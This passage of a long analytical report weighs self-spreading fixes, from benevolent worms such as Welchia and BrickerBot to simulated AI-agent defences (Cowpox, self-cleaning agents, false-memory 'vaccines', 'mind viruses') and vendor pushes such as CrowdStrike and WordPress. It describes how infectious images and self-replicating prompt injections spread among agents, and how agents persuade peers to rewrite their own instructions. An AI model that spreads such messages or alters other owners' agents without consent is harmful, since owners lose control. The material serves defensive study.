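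BrickerBot, which the security company Radware reported in April 2017, went further by damaging insecure devices so badly that they stopped working, which prevented a botnet from using them. Its creator, under the name Janit0r, claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices by the end of that year, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

BrickerBot belongs in this history because of its motive, but it wasn't a self-spreading fix, since a ruined device can't pass anything on. It is hard to call it a fix, because it destroyed working routers whose owners had usually done nothing more than buy them and plug them in, and its author could not restore them with a later correction.

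### Faults of the programs and faults of the method

Defenders can reasonably reply that these programs were badly made and that a competent author would do better. Bontchev's paper and Weaver and Ellis's article are the most useful sources for testing that reply. Bontchev asked members of an online forum about viruses why they thought a "good" virus was a bad idea, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Some, such as the bad reputation of the word "virus", concern public relations. The ones that matter here concern resources, compatibility, control, recall, the law and recognition.

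Wasted resources are mainly a fault of particular programs. Bontchev's forum complained that viruses use up storage, memory and processing time, and Welchia congested whole networks. But Wifatch and Hajime show that a self-spreading program can be much less disruptive. Less disruptive worms tend to spread more slowly, though. Weaver and Ellis note that a worm that adjusted its traffic to avoid congestion would spread more slowly than a hostile worm that didn't.

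A repair worm that starts even slightly later than a hostile one can save few computers, even if it spreads as fast, and a slower one would save even fewer. Weaver and Ellis simulated 300,000 vulnerable computers and two equally fast worms, one hostile and one repairing. When the repair worm started after the hostile one had infected only 30 computers, it typically saved fewer than 3% of the vulnerable computers. If both started together, the repair worm would be expected to save half. Weaver and Ellis assumed equal speed because an attacker could copy any improvement a defender made.

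A repair worm would need an automatic trigger to start early enough, but the best detectors of the time raised a false alarm about once a day. A false alarm might release a worm that disrupted the internet when there was no threat.

A repair worm's author could avoid the race by releasing it before any attack. But Weaver had already pointed out in August 2003 that if there is time for this, ordinary automatic updates will deliver the repair without a worm. That is true for any computer with a working updater. Automatic updates don't help abandoned devices, so people keep proposing repair worms for them.

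Any repair can break software it is incompatible with, and self-spreading makes this problem worse. Bransfield's organisation let administrators use another safeguard in place of a patch, because patches often broke its in-house programs. A supplier can publish what a patch requires, test it on common systems and hear from customers when it fails. But whoever releases a worm can't predict which systems it will reach, and as Bontchev observes, it may reach some that didn't exist when it was written.

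Even a well-made patch can do harm if it arrives at the wrong time. Weaver and Ellis describe a critical computer that is infected but still works, where a forced restart might do more damage than leaving the infection alone. Asking for permission first doesn't entirely solve this. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that must urgently run a program to keep a patient alive, but stops to wait for someone to approve or refuse the repair.

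Uninvited spread itself causes the loss of control. Better code can reduce the number of mistakes, but it can't limit how far each one spreads. Weaver and Ellis compare a repair worm with a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks a list of computers for flaws. If the list contains a wrong address, the scanner disturbs the computers at that address. A worm with the same error passes it to every later copy, and each copy can act on it.

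Recall is harder to classify. Bontchev calls finding and replacing every copy of a faulty virus "almost untreatable", and Welchia, which kept fetching an outdated patch, fits this description. An author has two obvious remedies. One is an expiry date, but Welchia had one and did its damage months before that date. The other is a permanent link through which the author can stop or update every copy, as in Wifatch and Hajime. This solves recall but gives one person command of all the repaired machines. However well the repair is written, a self-spreading fix for strangers' computers must therefore be either hard to recall or easy to turn into a botnet.

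The legal risk comes from the lack of permission, so an outsider who repaired a single computer by hand could face it too. Weaver and Ellis say that infecting a machine one doesn't own is a serious crime in most countries, whatever the intention, and a felony in the United States. Self-spreading adds to the risk because a worm may cross borders that its author never considered, whereas police cleaning up a botnet can at least try to stay within their court order. Weaver and Ellis warn that if a government-authorised worm did enough damage in another country, that country might treat it as an act of war.

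A repair worm that arrives uninvited can also be mistaken for a real attack. Ian Hameroff of the software company Computer Associates, whom Fisher quotes, compared Welchia to a doctor who makes uninvited house calls and whose qualifications are uncertain. Bontchev argues that antivirus programs would have to tell good viruses from bad ones, and that a false alarm harms users as much as a real infection because they spend the same time looking for the cause. The nine hours that the State Department lost are a fair example.

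A digital signature can prove who made a program, but the signature helps only if the owner has already decided to trust that maker. If security software let "good" worms through, attackers would imitate them or alter a copy. An AI agent faces the same problem when it receives advice from a source it doesn't know.

Contributors to Bontchev's forum also objected that an ordinary program could do anything a good virus could do, with less risk. Schneier (2008) argues in *Benevolent Worms* that good software distribution lets people choose options, adapts to the computer, is easy to stop or undo, and leaves a clear record of what is installed where. But each of these features makes a worm spread less well. Improving Welchia in all four ways would have turned it into something like an ordinary updater.

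The defenders are therefore right that bad workmanship explains the wasted resources, and partly right that it explains the incompatibility. The problems of control, legality and recognition depend on whether the owner gave the program permission to enter, so better workmanship would not solve them.

### Repair programs that ask first

Several people have tried to keep the speed of a worm while limiting it to machines it has permission to enter. Bransfield spent a night and a day fighting Welchia and still thought the idea of a good worm was worth exploring, provided it could never leave its intended network.

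Bontchev discusses an early design by Fred Cohen, the computer scientist who gave viruses their first formal definition. Cohen's "maintenance" virus would travel around a network deleting temporary files, but only on machines where an administrator had placed an invitation file. Bontchev objects that nothing proved where the program came from, so an attacker could easily alter it. Each machine could also delete its own temporary files on a schedule, without a virus.

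In Bontchev's own scheme, a company publishes a signed announcement of a program, and an owner who wants it publishes a signed request. A nearby distribution site then sends the program, and the program and the owner's computer each prove their identity before installation. Nothing happens without a valid request, and the owner can end the arrangement by withdrawing the request. If the owner also agrees, the program can then spread from that computer to others nearby, but only to those whose owners have requested it.

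He also approves of an antivirus program that a company distributes from its own server. When a PC tries to join the company's network, the server checks which version it has and offers the latest one. Users who refuse can't use the network. Bontchev admits that most people would call this a software update, but he counts it as a beneficial virus under Cohen's very broad definition because the program copies parts of itself to other computers.

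Dave Aitel's proposed "nematodes" were closer to ordinary worms. These repair programs would spread inside one organisation and check that they had permission before entering each machine. Weaver and Ellis write that the permission could come from a token on the machine, a central server or a map of permitted addresses. They object that an organisation that can install a token or run a server can also install a patch-management system, which sends updates directly to every machine on a list and no others. They also expect this to be faster, because the system doesn't have to search for its targets.

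The map is riskier because many organisations use the same internal addresses. A laptop could carry a repair program into another company's network, where the program would find addresses that match those of its home network. This is plausible, since Bransfield's outbreak began with a laptop that had just come back from a business trip.

Critics of repair worms have sometimes attacked a different idea. In 2008 a magazine reported that Milan Vojnovic and colleagues at Microsoft Research wanted software updates to pass between computers as worms do, and Schneier called this "a stupid idea" in a post. Readers who had looked at the research replied that it was about how quickly information spreads through a network, not about breaking into anything. Schneier added a note that Microsoft was trying to dispel the rumour. One reader suggested a compromise in which computers pass signed patches to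 each other but install them only with the user's permission.

Under that compromise, a neighbour's computer can carry a signed patch but doesn't control whether the owner installs it. If the neighbour tampers with the patch, the signature no longer matches. The owner still has to trust the supplier and its signing key, just as with a download from the supplier's own server.

Neither kind of proposal would spread fixes between owners without their consent. A nematode that stays inside one company's network carries out that company's own decision, however it travels. A patch that passes between consenting machines does cross from owner to owner, but it is an automatic update delivered by other machines, or just a notice if the owner must approve each installation. An OpenClaw owner who let the program accept signed updates from other copies would be making much the same choice as one who turned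 on its automatic updater.

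## Self-spreading fixes among AI agents: the experiments

Researchers have tried self-spreading fixes on AI agents only in simulation. In the main experiment, *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine millions of agents on phones and in vehicles, and a defender who controls only a few of them and can't alter the rest. The situation of independently deployed agents is similar. The defender's agents produce a "cure" for an attack, and the other agents then pass the cure on to each other.

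### The simulated outbreak

The simulation contains 128 agents. Each plays an invented character, such as Mary, a peppy mouse whose hobby is fashion. Each also has an album of ten images and a record of its last three exchanges. All use the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that reads both images and text. In each round, the program pairs the agents at random. One agent in each pair chooses an image from its album that suits the recent conversation and asks its partner about it. The partner answers and adds the image to its own album, which drops its oldest image if it is full.

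Other researchers published the attack in 2024 under the name AgentSmith. It starts with a doctored image in a single agent's album. An agent that has the image tends to pick it over its other images and then produces harmful text. The agent asking the question always sends its partner the image it picked, so the partner then has the doctored image too. Wu and colleagues call the image a virus.

The defender controls four of the 128 agents, or about 3%. These four check the answers in their own conversations, and when one finds something harmful, it replaces the suspect image with a harmless substitute. Other agents pick this substitute ahead of the virus, so it spreads the same way the virus does. Infected agents that receive the substitute stop showing the virus, and clean agents that receive it are immune until it drops out of their albums.

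The cure can take many rounds to reach an infected agent. Mary, for example, caught the virus in round 3 and was ready to pass it on in round 4, but she didn't meet an agent with the cure until round 25. From round 26 she handed out the cure instead.

### How far an infection spreads

A short equation describes the outbreak before anyone releases a cure. Let r be the share of agents that are infected. Let b be the chance that an infected agent infects a clean partner when it asks the question, and g the chance that an infected agent recovers in any one round. Then:

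change in r per round = b × r × (1 − r) ÷ 2 − g × r

The first part counts new infections. An infected agent asks the question in only half of the rounds, hence the division by two, and its partner is clean with probability 1 − r. The second part counts recoveries. The infection level stops changing when the two parts are equal, at r = 1 − 2g/b. If b is below 2g, recoveries outnumber new infections even when nearly every agent is clean, so the virus dies out.

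Suppose that b is 0.8. If g is 0.1, then 2g/b is 0.25, and infection settles at 75% of agents. Better recovery, with g at 0.3, reduces that share to 25% but doesn't end the outbreak. When g is above 0.4, 2g is more than b, and infection falls to zero.

The equation is the same whatever causes an agent to recover. A cure from another agent raises g, and so does an update from the supplier or an owner who notices something odd and deletes the image. A fix that makes agents harder to infect works equally well by lowering b. With g at 0.1, the virus dies out once b is below 0.2.

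Extending the equation slightly also gives the share of owners a fix has to reach. If a share v of the agents can't catch the virus, the chance that a partner is clean and vulnerable drops to 1 − v − r. The virus dies out once v reaches 1 − 2g/b, or 75% in the first example. If three-quarters of owners installed an ordinary update, the remaining quarter could refuse it without keeping the outbreak going.

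This weakens the case for forcing a fix on everyone but doesn't prove that voluntary updates would be enough. In the OpenClaw scans, fewer than three-quarters of the exposed copies had the fix. The values of b and g are also only illustrative. The equation assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other, but a real agent might deal with the same few partners every day, or with thousands of strangers.

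Cowpox adds a third group, the cured agents. Let e be the chance that a cured agent cures an infected partner, and h the chance that an infected agent reinfects a cured one. Wu and colleagues prove that the virus eventually disappears if e is greater than h. To keep the proof simple, they assume a very large population in which no agent recovers without the cure. The proof does not show a limit on how many agents misbehave before the virus disappears.

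### A cure that arrives late

Wu and colleagues ran the simulation for 64 rounds with four versions of the attack and two versions of the cure. The ranges below cover all these combinations.

| Measure | No defence | With Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share infected at one time | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Share infected at round 32 | 81–91% | 51–64% |
| Share infected at round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Share infected at some point by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

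The cure almost eliminated the virus by round 50, which is impressive for a defender with four agents. But by round 32 most of the agents had already caught it. Wu and colleagues estimate that the cure kept nearly 10% of agents from ever catching the virus. (Two of the no-defence runs have more agents infected at round 16 than had ever caught the virus by then, which is impossible under the ordinary meaning of those words. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but the difference at round 50 is far too large for such a slip to explain.)

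Whether a late cure is good enough depends on what an infected agent can do. In the simulation, it can only write something unpleasant in a chat, so little harm remains once it recovers. An agent with access to email and passwords could do damage in a single round that a cure 20 rounds later would not undo, such as leaking the passwords.

Cowpox has the same problem as the repair worms in Weaver and Ellis's simulation. It starts late, because its defenders can't produce a cure until the virus reaches one of them. Unlike the worms, it also heals agents that are already infected.

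More defenders shorten the wait. With 16 of them, the peak share of infected agents fell to about 40% and came earlier. When Wu and colleagues kept four defenders but increased the population from 128 to 512, the peak came later and was higher. Defenders' share of the population therefore seems to matter more than their number.

Sixteen of 128 agents is one in eight, so a defender would need 125,000 agents to hold the same share of a million. Few organisations other than a large supplier or platform could have that many, and a supplier can normally send its customers an update directly.

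### Mistakes that travel

A defending agent judges an answer by asking its own model whether the answer is harmful. When it asked once, it judged 84.7% of test answers correctly, with 2.8% false alarms and 12.5% misses. When it asked three times and counted the answer as harmful if any reply was "yes", it judged 89.1% correctly, with 7.9% false alarms and 3.0% misses. Each set of figures adds up to 100%, so the error rates are probably shares of all test answers. If so, the false alarm rates among harmless answers alone are higher than 2.8% and 7.9%.

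Wu and colleagues accept that the detector isn't very strong, but argue that neither missed detections nor false alarms matter much. A defender that misses the virus will usually meet it again. This argument is convincing, at least for an attack that spreads widely. They also say false alarms are rare because there are so few defenders.

The second argument is weaker, because the design spreads the result of each decision to other agents. Four defenders that each answer in about half of 64 rounds give roughly 128 answers. At the measured rates, four to ten of these would set off false alarms, each of which could release a substitute for an image that was never dangerous. A supplier that makes the same mistake can withdraw its update, but nobody in the simulation can recall a substitute once other agents are passing it around.

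The false alarms did little measured harm, however. Wu and colleagues gave every agent ordinary requests and had another model, GPT-4o, score the replies. Without an attack, Cowpox barely changed the scores. During an attack, the scores collapsed, then recovered as the cure spread. But the worst outcome of a false alarm in this setting was an unnecessary picture in an album. A fix that wrongly disconnected a tool or deleted a stored instruction could do much more harm, and no run of Cowpox included such a fix.

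The paper also lists three limits. First, the defenders tend to settle on one or two cure images, so as these spread, the agents may end up talking about the same few things. Second, the cure can't bring back all the information that agents lose in the process, and for now only the defenders keep backups. Third, all the tests were in a single environment, and both the attack and the cure would need changes to work elsewhere.

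Wu and colleagues varied that environment a little. In a population that mixed two models and two ways of choosing images, the virus was less effective and the cure worked almost as well as before. They expect Cowpox to work wherever the attack does, because both rely on almost the same mechanism.

Cowpox's main weakness as a repair is that it spreads through the same flaw as the virus, so it works only on agents that haven't been patched. Welchia at least tried to close the hole in Windows that it entered through. If a supplier changed how agents choose images so that a doctored image had no advantage, the virus would stop spreading and Cowpox would not be needed.

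It also gives a receiving agent no way to tell who made a cure. Ordinary agents in the simulation accept any image from any partner, which is how the attacker got in. Someone else could release a fake cure the same way, or an image that suppresses something the owner wanted to keep.

### Agents that clean themselves

A later defence avoids the shared cure. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, argue that a shared cure makes agents alike without restoring them. They say a cured agent favours the cure much as it once favoured the virus, and so hasn't gone back to choosing among its own images.

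They measure this with entropy, a standard measure of variety. If p is the share of choices that go to a particular image, the entropy is the sum of −p × log p over all the images. It is zero when agents always choose the same image and highest when they choose all the images equally often. Ma and colleagues prove that as the share of cured agents approaches 100%, the entropy falls towards that of the cured agents alone, which they assume is close to zero.

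Their measurements show a less extreme effect than the proof, but in the same direction. Over 64 rounds, agents with Cowpox kept 41–60% of the variety in a healthy population, compared with 27–29% for agents with no defence. Even with Cowpox, then, about half of the normal variety was lost.

The evidence on what the agents wrote is more mixed. On average, conversations in the cured population were about as varied in meaning as those in a healthy one, although they had drifted towards different subjects. "Alike" fairly describes the images the agents chose but is doubtful as a description of their conversations. Wu and colleagues had themselves warned of monotonous topics, so the two groups disagree mainly about how serious the problem is.

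Ma and colleagues call their alternative Foresight-Guided Local Purification. Before talking to anyone, each agent rehearses a few conversations with itself, playing several characters. In a healthy agent, the characters choose different images and give different answers, while in an infected agent they keep choosing the same image and giving similar answers. If both the images and the answers vary too little, the agent treats itself as infected.

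If the agent has changed suddenly, it deletes the newest image and the latest exchange. If the infection seems older, the agent splits its album in half and tests each half. It repeats this on any suspect half until only a few images remain, then deletes those. Nothing passes between agents, so there is no cure for an attacker to imitate.

With this defence, at most 5.47% of the 128 agents ever caught the virus. In most tests none did, because agents deleted it before the first conversation. When Ma and colleagues ran Cowpox under the same conditions, about 95–100% of agents caught the virus at some point. That is somewhat worse than Wu and colleagues reported, perhaps because Ma and colleagues started with four infected agents and counted infections through to round 64.

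The comparison is a little unfair to Cowpox, because Ma and colleagues' agents have their defence running before the attack begins, while Cowpox's starts only once the virus reaches a defender. But that difference in timing is also the practical lesson of the experiment, since an early defence in each agent prevented most of the infections that a late cure could only reverse.

Cowpox's effect in the retests also depended on the model. The highest share of agents infected at one time fell from 100% to 41% with LLaVA, but only from 91% to 83% with Qwen2-VL. The published infection figures for two other models, InternVL2 and InstructBLIP, are identical, probably because of a copying error. Self-cleaning stopped the virus on every model but didn't always preserve variety. With InternVL2, agents kept only 54% of the normal variety by the last round, though this was still three times as much as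 with Cowpox.

Self-cleaning also has drawbacks, which an owner would face even if no attack came. Its false-alarm rate was 6–7%. In a test on 1,000 agents, most of them infected, it removed 97.7% of the virus images but also removed 19.4% of the harmless ones. The rehearsals also roughly doubled the running time.

Every agent in these tests ran the defence, which leaves open the problem Cowpox was meant to solve. Somebody has to install the defence on thousands of agents whose owners may never hear of it or may not want to pay for twice the computing. According to the spread equation, protecting a large majority of agents might be enough to stop an outbreak, but that still takes a supplier with an update channel or owners who act on a notice.

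### Repair from a centre and repair for one user

*PropGuard* (2026) describes a program that watches a whole system of agents and traces a harmful message back through their conversations to its source. The program repairs the agents near the source, then replays the later conversations that the message affected. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, it did better than four guard models, which look only at the current message or the current state of one agent. The gap was widest for attacks through tools and memory.

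This is a good argument for central oversight, but the overseer has to be able to read every conversation and change any agent's memory. A company can do this with its own agents, but no one has such access to agents that belong to a thousand different owners, many of whom would have good reasons to refuse it. Replaying conversations is also harder outside a test, because an email can't be taken back once someone has received it.

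In *AgentAntibody*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach by giving one user's agent a growing library of "antibodies", records of what that user would and wouldn't accept. Their premise is that people seldom spell out everything they object to, so the agent has to learn it from particular cases.

This immunity is not shared with other agents. If the library reflects one person's wishes, copying it to someone else's agent could block things that the second person wants. An accountant might want an agent to refuse every request to forward invoices, while forwarding invoices could be most of what a sales office needs its agent to do. Spreading a safety fix to other owners makes less sense the more the fix depends on one owner's preferences.

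### Vaccines and warnings

A defence can also consist only of text. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds on a small group of agents working together in a simulated facility. One kind was a written safety instruction. The other, which they called a vaccine, consisted of false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely.

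The "tax" in the title is the loss in agents' ability to work together that can come with making them more secure. This loss may differ between the two kinds of text. A general instruction to be careful could make an agent suspicious of harmless requests too, whereas a memory of one bad request gives it an example to compare new requests with.

The vaccines have another drawback, which is that they leave a record of events that never happened. An owner who checked the agent's memory to find out what had happened might wrongly conclude that someone had attacked the system. Peigné and colleagues treated all the agents themselves, so the question of permission didn't arise. A stranger who inserted the same memories into someone else's agent would be doing what an attacker does when planting false memories, and only the intention would differ.

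*Mind Viruses* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for text. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, studied ideas or goals that agents adopt and then urge on other agents. They tested these "mind viruses" in a team of six programming agents and in a long chain of brief meetings between pairs. Harmless content spread more readily than harmful content. Enthusiasm for whales, for example, spread among agents using Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted openly harmful ideologies. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to both kinds.

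They then added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions, warning about self-spreading patterns of thought. The warning gave near-total immunity. *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, an article about the study, reports that of more than 150 messages designed to get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, none spread beyond the first agent it reached.

A fix of this kind is unusually easy to deploy. An owner can add a paragraph in a minute, or a supplier can include it in the default instructions of the next release, so it doesn't need to spread from agent to agent. But like any stored instruction, it can't guarantee that an agent won't take a given action. Someone should also measure its effect on cooperation, given the trade-off that Peigné and colleagues describe.

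Given the finding about harmless content, agents might readily adopt a real fix, since it is harmless. But an attacker can exploit the same tendency by making a harmful message resemble a fix. This disguise would work better if agents became used to accepting helpful changes from strangers.

### Agents that refuse to spread anything

These results suggest agents that learn to refuse self-spreading instructions would also refuse a self-spreading fix, though none of the studies tested this directly. A message that tells an agent to change its settings and pass the message on has the same form whether the change helps or harms, so an agent trained to react to the form would refuse both.

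Papadopoulos and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated self-copying as wrong in itself. The researchers couldn't produce a message that would spread on Sonnet, even one that called for a harmless action. One refusal by Gemini 3.1 Pro reads, in part: "Even if the current payload is benign, establishing a self-replicating mechanism is unsafe".

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI will also train future models against self-reproduction. On 25 September 2026, the company disclosed that its internal testing system had found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, although only in simulated environments. If the training succeeds and a well-meaning outsider releases a self-spreading fix in 2027, the best-protected agents might ignore it while the most neglected ones accept it. That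 would be quite a good outcome for a fix, but a malicious message would reach the same neglected agents.

One result from *Mind Viruses* counts against the inference. Agents with the warning often not only refused the message but also persuaded the infected agent to remove it from its own instructions, which passed on some of their immunity. They did this through advice, without any order to copy a text. A fix might therefore spread by persuasion, even among agents that would reject a command to adopt it.

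In the example that Papadopoulos and colleagues print, the cleaned agent wrote itself a note to be more sceptical and to stop blindly following instructions in its own file. It also wrote that it should consult other agents when unsure, which could give the next attacker a way in.

The inference also doesn't apply to a cure like Cowpox. The part of the program that selects images does the copying, so the cure can spread without the agent agreeing with it or even understanding it. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions would probably leave that part unchanged, and both the virus and the cure would keep spreading. Repairing the selection method would stop both.

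A developer could try to train an agent to make an exception for genuine fixes, but attackers would imitate whatever the agent looked for, as they would have done with "good" worms. The owner's ordinary updater avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a model to accept the fix. Training agents to resist self-spreading instructions therefore makes fixes passed between agents less likely to work, but doesn't interfere with automatic updates.

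### Simulated agents have no owners

None of these studies asked independent owners for consent. The agents in the Cowpox and self-cleaning simulations had no owners. Peigné et al. and Papadopoulos et al. set up all their own agents, *PropGuard* assumes one operator, and *AgentAntibody* serves one user at a time.

This is normal for early research, and nobody needs permission to alter a simulated agent. But Wu and colleagues justify a spreading cure by pointing to agents on other people's phones and vehicles, which the defender can't modify. In their impact statement, they nevertheless write that the method introduces no new threats and that they expect no ethical concerns. That is reasonable for the simulation, but on real phones the cure would change how strangers' agents behave without the strangers knowing. The agents would accept the cure, but that doesn't settle whether an agent can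 consent for its owner.

Leaving out the owners also affects the technical results, because real owners react to what they see. Some would notice that their agent kept returning to the same picture and would reset it, which might remove the cure along with the virus. Others would take an unexplained change for an attack and disconnect the agent, as the State Department did with its network when Welchia arrived. Either response would change the recovery rate in the spread equation, and disconnecting agents would add collateral damage that the simulations don't include.

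A small trial could fill part of this gap. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people who run their own agents, tell them exactly what a fix does, and let each choose between a notice, an automatic update and a signed fix from another participant's agent. They could record how many people refused, how long each route took and how often the fix broke something, which would give a first estimate of breakage for AI agents in real use.

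## Pushed fixes and collateral damage: vendors and platforms

Suppliers of ordinary software have been pushing changes to other people's machines for decades, and some have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. The collateral damage takes three forms:

1. The fix breaks the system it should repair.
2. The fix works, but it breaks something that relied on the old behaviour.
3. The fix breaks a great many systems at once, because they all received the same change.

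### Faults that hit a few systems

WordPress is a free program that runs millions of separately owned websites. In March 2026 its developers released version 6.9.2 to close several security holes. A limited number of sites then had trouble loading template files, which control how pages look, so the developers released 6.9.3 the same day. A day later, the security team discovered that some of the security fixes were incomplete and released 6.9.4 (WordPress, 2026). An owner who installed each release promptly therefore updated three times in two days to get the full repair.

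The October 2018 update to Windows 10 did the second kind of damage. Windows lets people move standard folders such as Documents to another drive, and some who had done so complained that the previous update had left them with empty duplicate folders. Microsoft added code to remove the duplicates. But some people had moved the folder without moving the files in it, and for them the October update deleted the old folder with everything inside. Microsoft put the losses at one in 10,000 installations and said it couldn't guarantee to recover the files (*Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders*, 2018).

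This update had reached only people who clicked "check for updates" when Microsoft paused it after two days. If the same fault had reached a hundred million PCs, about 10,000 people would have lost files.

A fault this rare is hard to catch in a small trial. If it affects one machine in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 machines has less than a 10% chance of including an affected machine. The supplier would need about 30,000 machines for a 95% chance, and the affected user would still have to notice the loss and report it. Microsoft later let its volunteer testers mark how serious a problem was, so that a few reports of lost files would stand out.

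A fix for an AI agent could easily repeat this mistake. Text planted by an attacker can survive in an agent's memory after a patch, so a supplier might delete any stored note that looks like an instruction. That would remove the attacker's text, but it would also remove an owner's reminder never to email a particular client on a Friday.

### CrowdStrike

The best-documented case of many computers failing at once began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file for its security program, Falcon, and crashed Windows computers around the world. Companies install Falcon to detect attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine.

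Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many belonged to organisations that run critical services. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* describes grounded flights, television channels off the air, and disruption at banks, hospitals and shops. Cybersecurity Dive reporter Eric Geller puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

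CrowdStrike sent updates to its customers' computers through two channels. One carried new versions of the program itself. The company tried these on its own machines first, then on early adopters, and each customer could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other channel carried what CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, files that define the suspicious behaviour the program looks for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), customers' choice of version didn't cover these files. A customer who had deliberately stayed two versions behind could still receive the faulty file within minutes of its release.

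The company described the files as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate and probably explains why the company released them with fewer precautions, but a data file that can crash a computer needs as much care as code. The same applies to an AI agent's stored instructions, which are only text but can change anything the agent does.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. In February 2024 the company added a way to detect attacks that abuse the messages Windows programs send each other. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs to check, but the program supplied only 20. This caused no problems for months because every earlier set of rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. One of the two new sets of rules in July required a specific value. The program tried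 to read the missing input, went past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

Several checks missed the error. CrowdStrike had run automated tests and a stress test, but they accepted anything in the 21st place. A separate checking program passed the July file because the program was written on the assumption that the 21st item would be there. CrowdStrike also cites the success of four earlier releases of the same type as one reason for its confidence in the fifth. None of those four had used the faulty part, so their success was weaker evidence than it seemed.

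The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, or 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off during that time escaped. CrowdStrike noticed and reversed the mistake fairly quickly, but it had no staged rollout for this type of file, so 78 minutes was enough to reach millions of machines. If the company had spread the same installations evenly over 24 hours and stopped after 78 minutes, the file would have crashed about 460,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. (This assumes that a smaller number of crashes would have raised the alarm just as fast.)

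Reverting the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected version. Restarting a machine several times on a wired connection sometimes gave it enough time to do so. Otherwise, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* explains, someone had to start it in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this on every computer unless their administrators could automate it. Computers with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key.

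CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that the company offered automated repairs from 22 July and that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by the evening of 29 July. Recovery took ten days, although the faulty update had been distributed for only 78 minutes. Meanwhile, criminals circulated a fake recovery manual and fake Falcon updates, which made it risky for owners to search for help.

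The update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so it was also less urgent than a patch for a flaw under attack. Running it on a small group of machines for a few hours before releasing it more widely would have done little harm. CrowdStrike argues that such content has to go out as fast as attackers move, which is surely true for some threats.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for these files and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also corrected the count and made the program check the length of the list before reading from it. The length check may matter most, because it limits the harm from the next bad file no matter how that file gets through.

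Microsoft also changed its rules and now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). The company is also working to let their products run outside the kernel, where a crash is less likely to bring down the whole computer. Another feature lets Microsoft send repairs to computers that can no longer start properly. It is on by default in Windows 11 Home, while administrators decide whether to use it in business editions. This feature would have reduced the need to repair computers in person in July 2024, but it is another channel into people's computers that could deliver faulty changes or be hijacked.

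### Forced updates on WordPress

WordPress resembles independently deployed AI agents more closely than Falcon does. Its sites have separate owners who run the same program and add plugins from many authors, much as OpenClaw owners do. WordPress.org, which distributes the program and most plugins, has repeatedly pushed security fixes to these sites, and this has largely worked.

In October 2020 a researcher found a serious flaw in Loginizer, a WordPress plugin used on more than a million sites. The developers released a fix on 16 October, and WordPress.org pushed it to every site running the plugin on WordPress 3.7 or later. The developers kept the details private until owners had time to update. WP Tavern's *Loginizer Plugin Gets Forced Security Update for Vulnerabilities Affecting 1 Million Users* (2020) reports that some owners were surprised because they had never turned on automatic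 plugin updates, but it mentions no broken sites. Engadget's *Millions of WordPress sites receive forced patch for critical plugin flaw* describes a case in which the developers of UpdraftPlus, a backup plugin, asked for a forced patch themselves, to fix a flaw that let anyone with an account on a site download its entire database.

Samuel Wood of the WordPress.org plugin team told owners who complained about the Loginizer update that they could turn such automatic updates off, so "forced" is a little too strong, though the setting was well hidden. One WP Tavern reader objected that the documentation promised background updates only in "special cases" without defining them, and called the feature a backdoor. Another, who usually installed updates within an hour, wanted to be present in case one conflicted with another plugin. The researcher who found the flaw complained that no document explained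 who decides on a forced update, or how.

Wood's reply to these complaints suggests why the damage was small. WordPress.org used the power only in extreme cases, and it required plugin authors to prepare the fix separately for each major version. Sites could therefore get the fix without an upgrade that brought unrelated changes. Dozens of people could also see each release before it went out.

The largest recent test came on 17 July 2026, when WordPress enabled forced updates to version 7.0.2 to close two flaws known as wp2shell. TIC's en la Web's *Wp2shell y la actualización forzada* (2026), a post by a Spanish blogger, reports that clients who had switched off automatic updates woke up to find 7.0.2 installed. This is one person's account, but if it is typical, the update was closer to truly forced than the Loginizer fix was. WordPress VIP, a managed hosting service, made the decision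 for its customers. Its *WordPress 7.0.2 security release* (2026) told them that the company had already updated their sites and they didn't need to do anything.

Working attacks appeared publicly within hours of the release, and by 21 July attackers were exploiting the flaws on a large scale (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*). An owner who updated weekly could easily have been too late, so a push on the first day must have protected some sites. But none of these accounts gives the number of break-ins the push prevented. A fair estimate would compare sites that received the update on 17 July with similar sites that didn't, and also count the sites the update broke.

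The push also missed many sites. The Japanese hosting company Xserver was still updating vulnerable customer sites around 31 July, two weeks after the push. It announced the updates only on 24 August and emailed the affected customers the next day (山本, 2026, *エックスサーバー、wp2shell対応で顧客のWordPressを更新*). If the update had broken a customer's shop on 1 August, the customer could have spent three weeks looking for the cause without knowing that Xserver had changed the site.

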